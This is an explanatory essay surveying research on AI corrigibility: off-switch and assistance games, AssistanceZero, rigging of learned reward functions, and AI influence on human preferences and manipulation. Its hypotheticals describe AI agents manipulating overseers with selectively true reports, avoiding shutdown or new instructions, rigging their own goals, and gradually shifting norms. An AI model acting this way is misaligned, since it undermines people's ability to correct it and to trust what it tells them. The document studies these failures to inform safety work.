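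The theorems about the off-switch game don't apply to such an AI because they assume that its beliefs about θ are correct. One proposed check is to have the AI follow orders for a while and let it act on its own judgment only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey describes an AI that passes this check but is still wrong because it treats two different actions as one. In the laboratory, the staff might always pour used solvent into a waste container, while the agent's model has only one action, "dispose of the solvent". The model predicts the staff perfectly, but once the agent acts on its own judgment, it pours the solvent down the sink.

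Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, with rigorously verifiable code, that overrides the rest of the system even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The AI would also need a small incentive to keep the module. Nayebi's agents, which prioritize access to the off switch over their task, don't rely on uncertainty about θ either.

### What the person doesn't know

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is the old or the new type. Each combination is equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

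| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Their best joint policy has the AI act without asking her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the AI.

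Garber and colleagues, including Russell, proved that if one player knows everything the other knows, that player can safely make every decision. When each player knows something the other doesn't, the results are harder to predict. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the AI stops asking about one type of code, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the AI send the person messages can also make it ask less. In some games, giving it one more possible message changes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

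In all these games, less deference leads to a higher shared payoff. Garber and colleagues caution that this payoff may leave out some of what people care about, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to raise it is a concern. They also assume that the game has a single round, the person is rational, and asking doesn't lower the payoff. They treat their examples as warnings and don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

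### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. Only the person sees the blueprint. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, and both receive +1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

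Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy by trial and error without learning a model. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. It couldn't see the goal, so most of its early blocks were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on what the person did. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the building itself.

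AssistanceZero separates prediction from the choice of actions. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. That search needs the result of each move, but an assistant doesn't know the goal or what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains one neural network to produce four outputs from the history of the game: actions likely to be good, the value of the situation, a prediction of the blueprint and a prediction of the person's next action. The search uses these outputs to look ahead. After each batch of games, training moves the first output toward the actions the search chose and corrects the other three using what happened, including the true blueprint.

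The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 houses that they had not seen in training, with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well with the search switched off after training, so its lead did not come from extra computation during the test.

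An assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated person may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models with data from five people who built houses in 18 recorded sessions. Models that maximized reward predicted people's actions poorly and finished a house in about ten minutes, while people completed 80% of one in that time. Models that imitated people predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them completed only about 41% in ten minutes. The most useful model suggested actions by imitation and chose among them by search. It completed 75% in ten minutes and predicted people's actions nearly as well as pure imitation.

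The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two approaches that resemble how present assistants are trained. One assistant learned to predict the person's actions without seeing the blueprint, and took the actions it was confident she would take. The other had further training on recordings of an expert helper. The new simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the first assistant, 241 with the second, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

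In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the assistant trained on expert recordings, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the assistant trained on recordings an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the others like them.

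AssistanceZero is the closest existing system to a brain-like agent that plays an assistance game, since it plans with learned predictions about a person. It shows that a planner can act well while uncertain about a very large set of goals, but it shows little about safety, because the game has no stop button and the assistant has nothing to gain by avoiding correction. The programmers also defined a goal in advance as a grid of blocks, and they gave the network the correct blueprint for every training game.

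### Learning to cooperate, and reading signals

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies how a person and an assistant might come to understand each other over many rounds of a game. In each round, the person learns her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds after seeing only her action. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5^10 × 5^5, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

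The assistant in this scheme needs no human model. For each action the person might take, it runs a separate learner to find which response gives the highest reward. But the assistant observes the true reward after every round, and the guarantee assumes that the person follows her half of a computed plan. A laboratory has no instrument that measures how well a delivery served the staff's real wishes. If it had one, the programmers could use its readings as an ordinary reward.

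The assistant in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, sees no reward and has to infer the goal from what the person does. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The robot thinks there is a 25% chance that she wants the wide shape. Suppose she does, and places her block at the side. A person who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while a person who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. The robot's estimate therefore rises only to

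0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4,

so it places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had placed her block on top instead, the robot would have taken this as proof that she wanted the tall shape. She has no way to correct it, however rational it believes her to be. This happens whenever its initial estimate for the wide shape is below one third.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that she chooses her action partly to inform it. A person who wanted the tall shape would place her block on top, since that removes all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. She can then correct the robot with a single action, whatever it believed beforehand. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this works, without any loss to the person, in games where every goal has its own signal. The proof requires a known list of goals, a shared prior and a nearly rational person. Earlier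 researchers worried that such a robot would misread people who aren't trying to teach. Someone who wanted the tall shape but carelessly started at the side would get the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that even if the robot's model of her is wrong, the robot responds more to what she does, which gives her more control over the outcome.

### In a brain-like agent

A brain-like agent's world model would also learn to predict people, but nobody would tell it the right answer about what they want. It would have to infer this from their behavior, and the same behavior can fit very different wishes. The laboratory's staff choose the standard plan 95% of the time and the shortcut, which uses up a shared solvent, 4.9% of the time. A common assumption is that people choose an option with a probability proportional to

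exp(value/β),

where β measures how noisy their choices are. If β is 1, the records imply that the staff value the standard plan 3.0 more than the shortcut. If β is 10, the difference is 29.6. The staff might also not know that the solvent is there to use, in which case the records say little about whether they would mind. Now suppose that a faster version of the shortcut is worth 5 more to them than the old one. An agent that assumes β = 1 will take it, and one that assumes β = 10 will not. Further records of the same kind can't tell the agent which assumption is right.

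Even if the agent correctly inferred people's preferences, that would not make it care about them. The forum question *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* calls learning people's true preferences the easy step, because even a permanently misaligned agent would want to know them for its own purposes. If the reward module measures only speed and completeness, a brain-like agent will predict a staff member's button press much as it predicts the weather. The agent learns from the press that its run will end, but nothing about the run's value as measured by its value function. To play an assistance game, the agent has to want what the person wants, and the programmers would have to install that goal, with all the difficulties of installing any other.

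The programmers could try to use the reward module as a clue to what people want. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes inverse reward design, a method by Hadfield-Menell and others in which the agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they really want, given the situation they had in mind. The agent would then infer from the laboratory's reward for speed that the staff like fast deliveries under ordinary conditions, but would remain uncertain whether they mind losing the solvent. In a brain-like agent, however, the reward shapes the value function directly, whether or not the agent regards it as evidence. The programmers would have to keep the written reward out of the value function's training and give it to the planner as information.

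The value function also has to represent uncertainty. If it gave the cheaper reagent a single number, that number would be the average, −2, and the planner couldn't tell from it that the change is worth either 10 or −20, or that a question would settle which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent can safely replace an uncertain reward with its average only if the agent can't learn more about the reward. The brain-like planner would have to score each plan under several hypotheses about what people want, and predict how the staff's answers would change the probability of each hypothesis. AssistanceZero could learn the value of waiting for more information because its training used the true rewards of finished games.

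Continual learning makes matters worse because the agent grows more confident about what people want while its plans become harder for people to judge correctly. If the staff misjudged 10% of its plans, they could still expect the agent to ask when it was 90% confident. If they misjudged 30%, it would go ahead without asking at the same level of confidence. The agent's human model also changes as the agent learns, so the model might merge actions that people consider different, as in Carey's example, long after the programmers had checked it. And the agent can influence the preferences it is trying to learn.

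### Where the prior comes from

The agent's behavior depends heavily on which hypotheses about people's wishes it starts with. Programmers could write these by hand, which would let them inspect the list and limit how confident the agent becomes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* raises the question of whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that favor deferring. In the reagent example, they could stipulate that the agent never puts the chance that a plan is harmful below 6%. It would then ask every time, provided that the staff decide wrongly no more than 10% of the time. At an error rate of 30%, the minimum would have to be nearly 18%. Such a minimum makes the agent do worse when it has good reason to be sure. If a plan really is 99.9% likely to be good and the staff's error rate is 10%, asking has an expected value of 8.99, compared with 9.97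 for acting.

A list written by hand is also bound to leave things out. If it covers speed, cost and purity but not the needs of other groups, the agent gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the staff care about the solvent, and no evidence can raise that probability. The agent would attribute their objections to error. The programmers could add a hypothesis that the staff want something not on the list, but it would make no definite predictions, so the agent couldn't learn much from testing it.

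A language model would supply a much wider range of hypotheses. People often write complaints about someone using up a shared supply, and a language model prompted to list what a laboratory's staff might mind would probably include this. Laidlaw and colleagues propose, but have not tested, an assistance game for chatbots in which one language model simulates a person with a hidden task and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed it. Such a prior may also be wrong about particular people, and overconfident. It covers wishes that people have written about, so it would be least reliable in the new situations that a capable agent creates. The agent would also have to translate the language model's descriptions into the unlabeled variables of its own world model, and it could gain by mistranslating them.

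An agent that learned its human model from scratch would avoid the translation, and its hypotheses could grow along with the rest of its knowledge. It might come to understand what people want well simply because that helps to predict them, as children seem to do. But it would start with few ideas about human wishes, and it might harm people before it learned better. The programmers would have the least control over its confidence, because they would not know which variables expressed it. The Minecraft experiments give a small reason for caution. An assistant that had learned only to predict people's actions built 2.3% of the house, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero. Part of the difference may come from the first assistant's lack of planning, but it had also never seen a blueprint, whereas AssistanceZero had learned from them.

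## When the agent can change what people want

In an assistance game, θ (what the person wants) stays the same while the machine learns it. Real people change their minds, and a capable agent can cause them to. Suppose the laboratory's staff don't want the equipment to run unattended overnight. Every week the agent reports how many hours an overnight run would have saved. Each report is true, but the agent never mentions the near accidents on past night shifts. After six months, the staff ask it to run the equipment overnight.

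Once the staff's preferences have changed, an agent in an assistance game acts on the new ones, and an approval-directed agent chooses a plan that its overseer now rates highly. The stop button still works, but nobody wants to press it. All three safeguards depend on human judgment, which the agent has changed.

To forbid this, programmers would need to distinguish precisely between informing people and manipulating them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs, but disagree about how to tell the two apart. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason. The weekly reports don't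 clearly do this, since the staff reasoned correctly from what they knew. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on human-robot interaction, instead considers whose interests the influence serves, but the staff now think that overnight runs serve their interests.

### Rigging and influencing a learned goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the parent's answer settles the matter. Banking is easier, so it brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1.

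A learning process gives each reward function R a probability after a history h of actions and observations. It is *uninfluenceable* if those probabilities come only from what the agent has learned about its environment μ:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h)

The sum runs over all possible environments. In an uninfluenceable process, the right reward function is a fact about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. A process is *unriggable* if the average of the reward functions the agent expects to learn doesn't depend on its policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, depending on what the child knows about the parents.

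| What the child knows | What choosing a parent does | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Reveals a settled answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Leaves the odds at 50%, but can change the answer | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

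In the second case, suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the right career were a fact about the world, it would have to be both banking and medicine, because asking the mother always settles on banking and asking the father always settles on medicine.

An agent can exploit such a process even though it can't change the odds. In another example, a coin toss decides which color an agent plays at chess, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. Its goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

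Riggable processes are worse, because an agent that learns by one may accept a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career follows, the child in the third case still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But the child would have done better by asking the father, whether judged as a banker or as a doctor. An agent that learns by an unriggable process never accepts such a loss.

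Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world where each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct one. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask, because until it asked, it gave both careers equal weight and collecting the banker's money seemed worth 4.9. Under the correct reward function, that trip earned −0.1, while an agent that went straight for the stethoscope earned 0.9. A laboratory agent with this flaw would skip the meeting where it expects new instructions.

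The proposed repair resembles the counterfactual oracle. If programmers tell an agent to maximize the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write that function itself. If they instead tell it to maximize the function that someone would have written had nobody turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The repair works for any learning process, but Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. The designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". After five years with a brain-like agent, a laboratory where nobody had turned it on would also be largely imaginary, and its staff would never have heard of most of the decisions the agent faces.

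### Which version of a person counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model these changes mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, θ stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each of the AI's actions affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, and the same event can score differently under different values of θ.

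In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially scores this at −100, but at +100 once he believes the theories. Doing nothing scores 0. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. No policy is best by both of Bob's standards, because his original one favors doing nothing and his later one favors showing him the theories.

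We can't tell from the numbers alone that this is wrong, because they could be the same if the AI were teaching Bob a language and he hated the first lesson but loved the rest. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may sometimes not determine the right objective.

Two more of their examples help explain the comparison below. In the first, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. In the second, clickbait pleases readers now but makes them distrust later recommendations.

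| Whose judgment scores each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at that moment | The AI converts Bob |
| The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| The person at the start | If Bob already believes the theories, the AI keeps him that way; it also pushes Derek into poetry |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help people improve further, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
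| The person at that moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | In most of the examples, the AI may only do nothing |
| The person now, counting one step only | The AI shows clickbait and is less capable |
| One version that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and the AI may still push Derek into poetry |
| Every possible version, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | Often, as with Bob, the AI may only do nothing |

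Each objective either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The last one, devised by Carroll and colleagues, comes closest to a guarantee, but it gives every version of a person a veto. In the laboratory, the staff's earlier selves, who disliked overnight runs, could block them forever, even after someone had installed fire protection and everyone had sensibly changed their minds.

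Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that plans further ahead has more reason to gradually change what people want, while one that plans less far ahead ignores the later harm from clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every possible θ and how each action changes it. A real AI would have to learn this, so their result is, if anything, optimistic. They take some comfort from the fact that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to account for changing preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their model. It also gives up on guaranteed neutrality, and aims to govern the influence that AI systems will inevitably have.

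### The argument from free will

Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no precise definition. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* traces the everyday notion of manipulation to the way people handle what they can't predict. Someone watching a man drink coffee can't predict each movement of his hand but knows that the cup will reach his mouth, and so sees him as wanting the coffee. People see themselves in the same way, as a self whose wishes cause events but have no causes of their own. Learning what causes a wish then feels like losing some freedom. A person who learns that an empty stomach releases a hormone that makes people want food may feel slightly like the hormone's puppet.

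If someone lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the press back to the liar's will instead of Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks ideas such as empowerment, helpfulness and responsibility depend on the same kind of tracing. But every wish has causes, so the tracing has no natural stopping point. He expects a capable AGI's concepts to match the world more and more closely, and its desires to attach to those concepts. It would come to see people as systems that respond predictably to pushes, like rocks someone is trying to balance, and a desire not to manipulate them would lose its meaning.

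A young AGI might develop the same intuitions about free will that people have, and people have accomplished a great deal with theirs. Byrnes responds by comparing these intuitions to another faulty one. The moon seems to follow a person walking at night, yet that person can calculate lunar trajectories at work, because the work relies on physics. An AGI that wanted to predict people well would likewise rely on its better model, which doesn't include the idea of manipulation.

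People who learn how to change others' desires usually keep doing it and call it inspiration or leadership. Byrnes points out that "counsel" and "manipulation" often differ mainly in whether the person using the word approves. Asking the person who was changed can't settle which it was, because a successfully brainwashed person is glad of it.

One commenter replied that deception, at least, can be defined without referring to free will. An AI deceives a person if it gives them false or partial information that predictably leads them to serve the AI's goals. This definition is clear when the person's preferences are fixed, but much less clear when the AI's influence changes those preferences.

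The claim that a well-informed agent would drop the concept of manipulation also seems too strong. An agent that works with people has to predict what they will object to, and the concept of "what people call manipulation" remains useful for that, however well the agent understands the causes of their wishes. But that concept depends on what people complain about, which the agent can influence.

### Definitions that Byrnes rejects

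One of several candidate definitions Byrnes considers is Max Harms's stopgap, a penalty for changing a person's basic values from what they would have been without the AI. When asked which values are basic, Harms divided planning into a part that models the world and a part that judges outcomes. He gave the example of planning to drive home through a small town, then taking a detour after learning that an accident had closed the road. The news changed his plan but not how he judged outcomes.

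The idea is too abstract for Byrnes to use, because the only goals he knows how to give a brain-like AGI are simple and concrete, closely tied to people's feelings, or checkable by direct calculation. Harms's division is also less clean for a learner whose experiences change both parts, as when a visit to a pig farm teaches a person facts and changes how much they care about pigs.

Another definition distinguishes counsel from manipulation by whether the AI moves a person toward or away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Byrnes wonders whether such reflection has a definite result, whether a person would stay sane through it, and whether people could still correct an AI that served it.

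Demski suggested a more modest standard. People normally trust their later opinions over their present ones, with exceptions such as opinions formed when drunk. He calls a change of mind legitimate if the person would trust it in this way. Many people refuse heroin even though they know that trying it would make them want more, because they don't consider that change legitimate. An AI might learn the standard by predicting the results of a slow process of deliberation that people trust. Demski admits that he hasn't explained what makes a change legitimate, and expects the answer to be as complex as human values.

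Another commenter described a proposal in which an AI acts only if the person's future selves would approve on balance, counting the selves that would result from every action it could have taken. The AI would not show an advertisement that persuaded viewers to want a world full of paperclips, because most of those selves would never have seen it and would disapprove. However, the method requires deciding how much weight each future gets. If one experience would make someone care more about cats and nothing would make them care less, the result depends on the weight given to futures that include that experience.

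Byrnes finds more merit in an AI that informs people without aiming at any particular conclusion. The weekly reports would fail this test if the agent chose them to win permission for overnight runs. He objects that an AI can't explain something new and difficult unless it cares whether people understand, and he most wants an AGI to explain its discoveries about AI safety. One commenter proposed that the AI should care whether people fully understand the evidence and arguments, but not whether they accept the conclusion. This seems the most practical reply, but it covers only part of the problem. If the staff fully understand five arguments for overnight runs but never hear a sixth argument against them, the agent has still steered the decision. The rule would also have to govern which arguments the agent looks for.

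Jacob Cannell had proposed an AI that increases human empowerment, roughly people's ability to control their future. Byrnes read him as hoping that an AGI would learn not to be manipulated itself and then extend that protection to people. Byrnes objected that an AGI that wants paperclips would protect its goal but would not share the human experience of still finding out what one wants. Cannell replied that this was not his argument. He agreed that an AI seeking only its own empowerment would be dangerous, and said that one seeking human empowerment might find that manipulating people served that goal best. He considers this a trade-off that every alignment method faces, much as parents do.

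Another option is to let people decide for themselves what counts as manipulation. One commenter would tell an obedient AI not to manipulate him by his own standards and to report any borderline cases. Another replied that if the AI also wanted a world full of pink ponies, it would look for methods of persuasion that he wouldn't call manipulation at the time, but would if he could see the whole plan in advance. The first commenter thought a future he had accepted in this way would be good enough, as long as the AI answered his questions honestly. The second expected the AI to make sure he never asked the right questions.

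A commenter offered a reason to think that a precise definition of manipulation exists, even though nobody has found it. They argued that a general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into smaller ones, and that it would fail if the part working on a subgoal could overwrite the other parts' goals whenever this helped. Any working intelligence must therefore contain some rule against manipulation among its parts. Byrnes answered that, in people, the larger goal stays in the background while they work on a detail. Even if the commenter is right, a rule that protects parts with a shared purpose might not protect people from an agent whose purposes differ from theirs.

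### How outcome goals wear down norms

The problem is especially serious for a brain-like agent. It can use its model of people to predict how each staff member will react to each true sentence it could say, and its planner can search through those sentences. It also works with the same people for years. *Responsible Personalisation* warns that personalized influence builds up over long interactions, and that even a brief interaction can lead to decisions about trust that are hard to undo.

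A brain-like agent may also have two kinds of goals. In Byrnes's plan, Sympathy Reward leads to goals about outcomes, and Approval Reward leads to norms such as honesty. He worries that the outcome goals will prevail in the long run without the agent breaking a norm. Suppose the laboratory agent wants more deliveries and also wants to stay within what the staff find acceptable. At first, the staff accept letting the equipment run unattended for one hour. Each month the agent proposes a run 10% longer than the last, and they agree because the difference is small and the last run went well. After two years the equipment runs unattended for almost ten hours, which nobody would have accepted at the start.

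The outcome goal pushes the agent in the same direction every month. The norm rules out some steps, but it doesn't reverse earlier shifts in the staff's opinion, because its standard is whatever the staff currently think. A norm tied to their original opinion would prevent this drift, but it would also prevent sensible changes. An AGI that wanted as much pleasure in the world as possible could shift a whole society's norms in this way while thinking of its influence as helpful advice.

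Byrnes isn't sure how bad this would be. The agent might notice the pattern in its own behavior, see it as wrong and stop. As with myopic agents, he doubts that an AGI without goals about outcomes could solve hard problems. He expects that whoever proves the Riemann hypothesis will badly want to know why it is true or to become famous. He also considers making the AGI bad at influencing people, like a brilliant engineer with no social sense, but expects a capable one to learn the skill eventually. He suspects that human norms may also shift toward pleasure over a long enough time.

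### What also applies to language models

Manipulation is hard to define no matter how an AI works, and the results of Armstrong and colleagues and of Carroll and colleagues don't depend on how it works either. Because raters score an answer after reading it, Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training on human ratings to the objective that counts only the person's final judgment. Without special precautions, a model can learn to win raters over by flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out. Carroll and colleagues see the flattery already observed in chatbots as consistent with this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that a model which learns one user's values and weaknesses could tailor its persuasion to them and gradually shift what the user wants in commercially or politically useful directions.

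The problem is milder in current language models for two reasons. Their weights normally stay fixed, so a model doesn't learn from months of conversation which arguments work on a particular user unless developers give it a memory or train it on that user's reactions. Their behavior also comes largely from imitating people, who rarely plan to change someone's values over several years. Developers weaken both protections when they personalize a model or reward it for what users do over a longer period.
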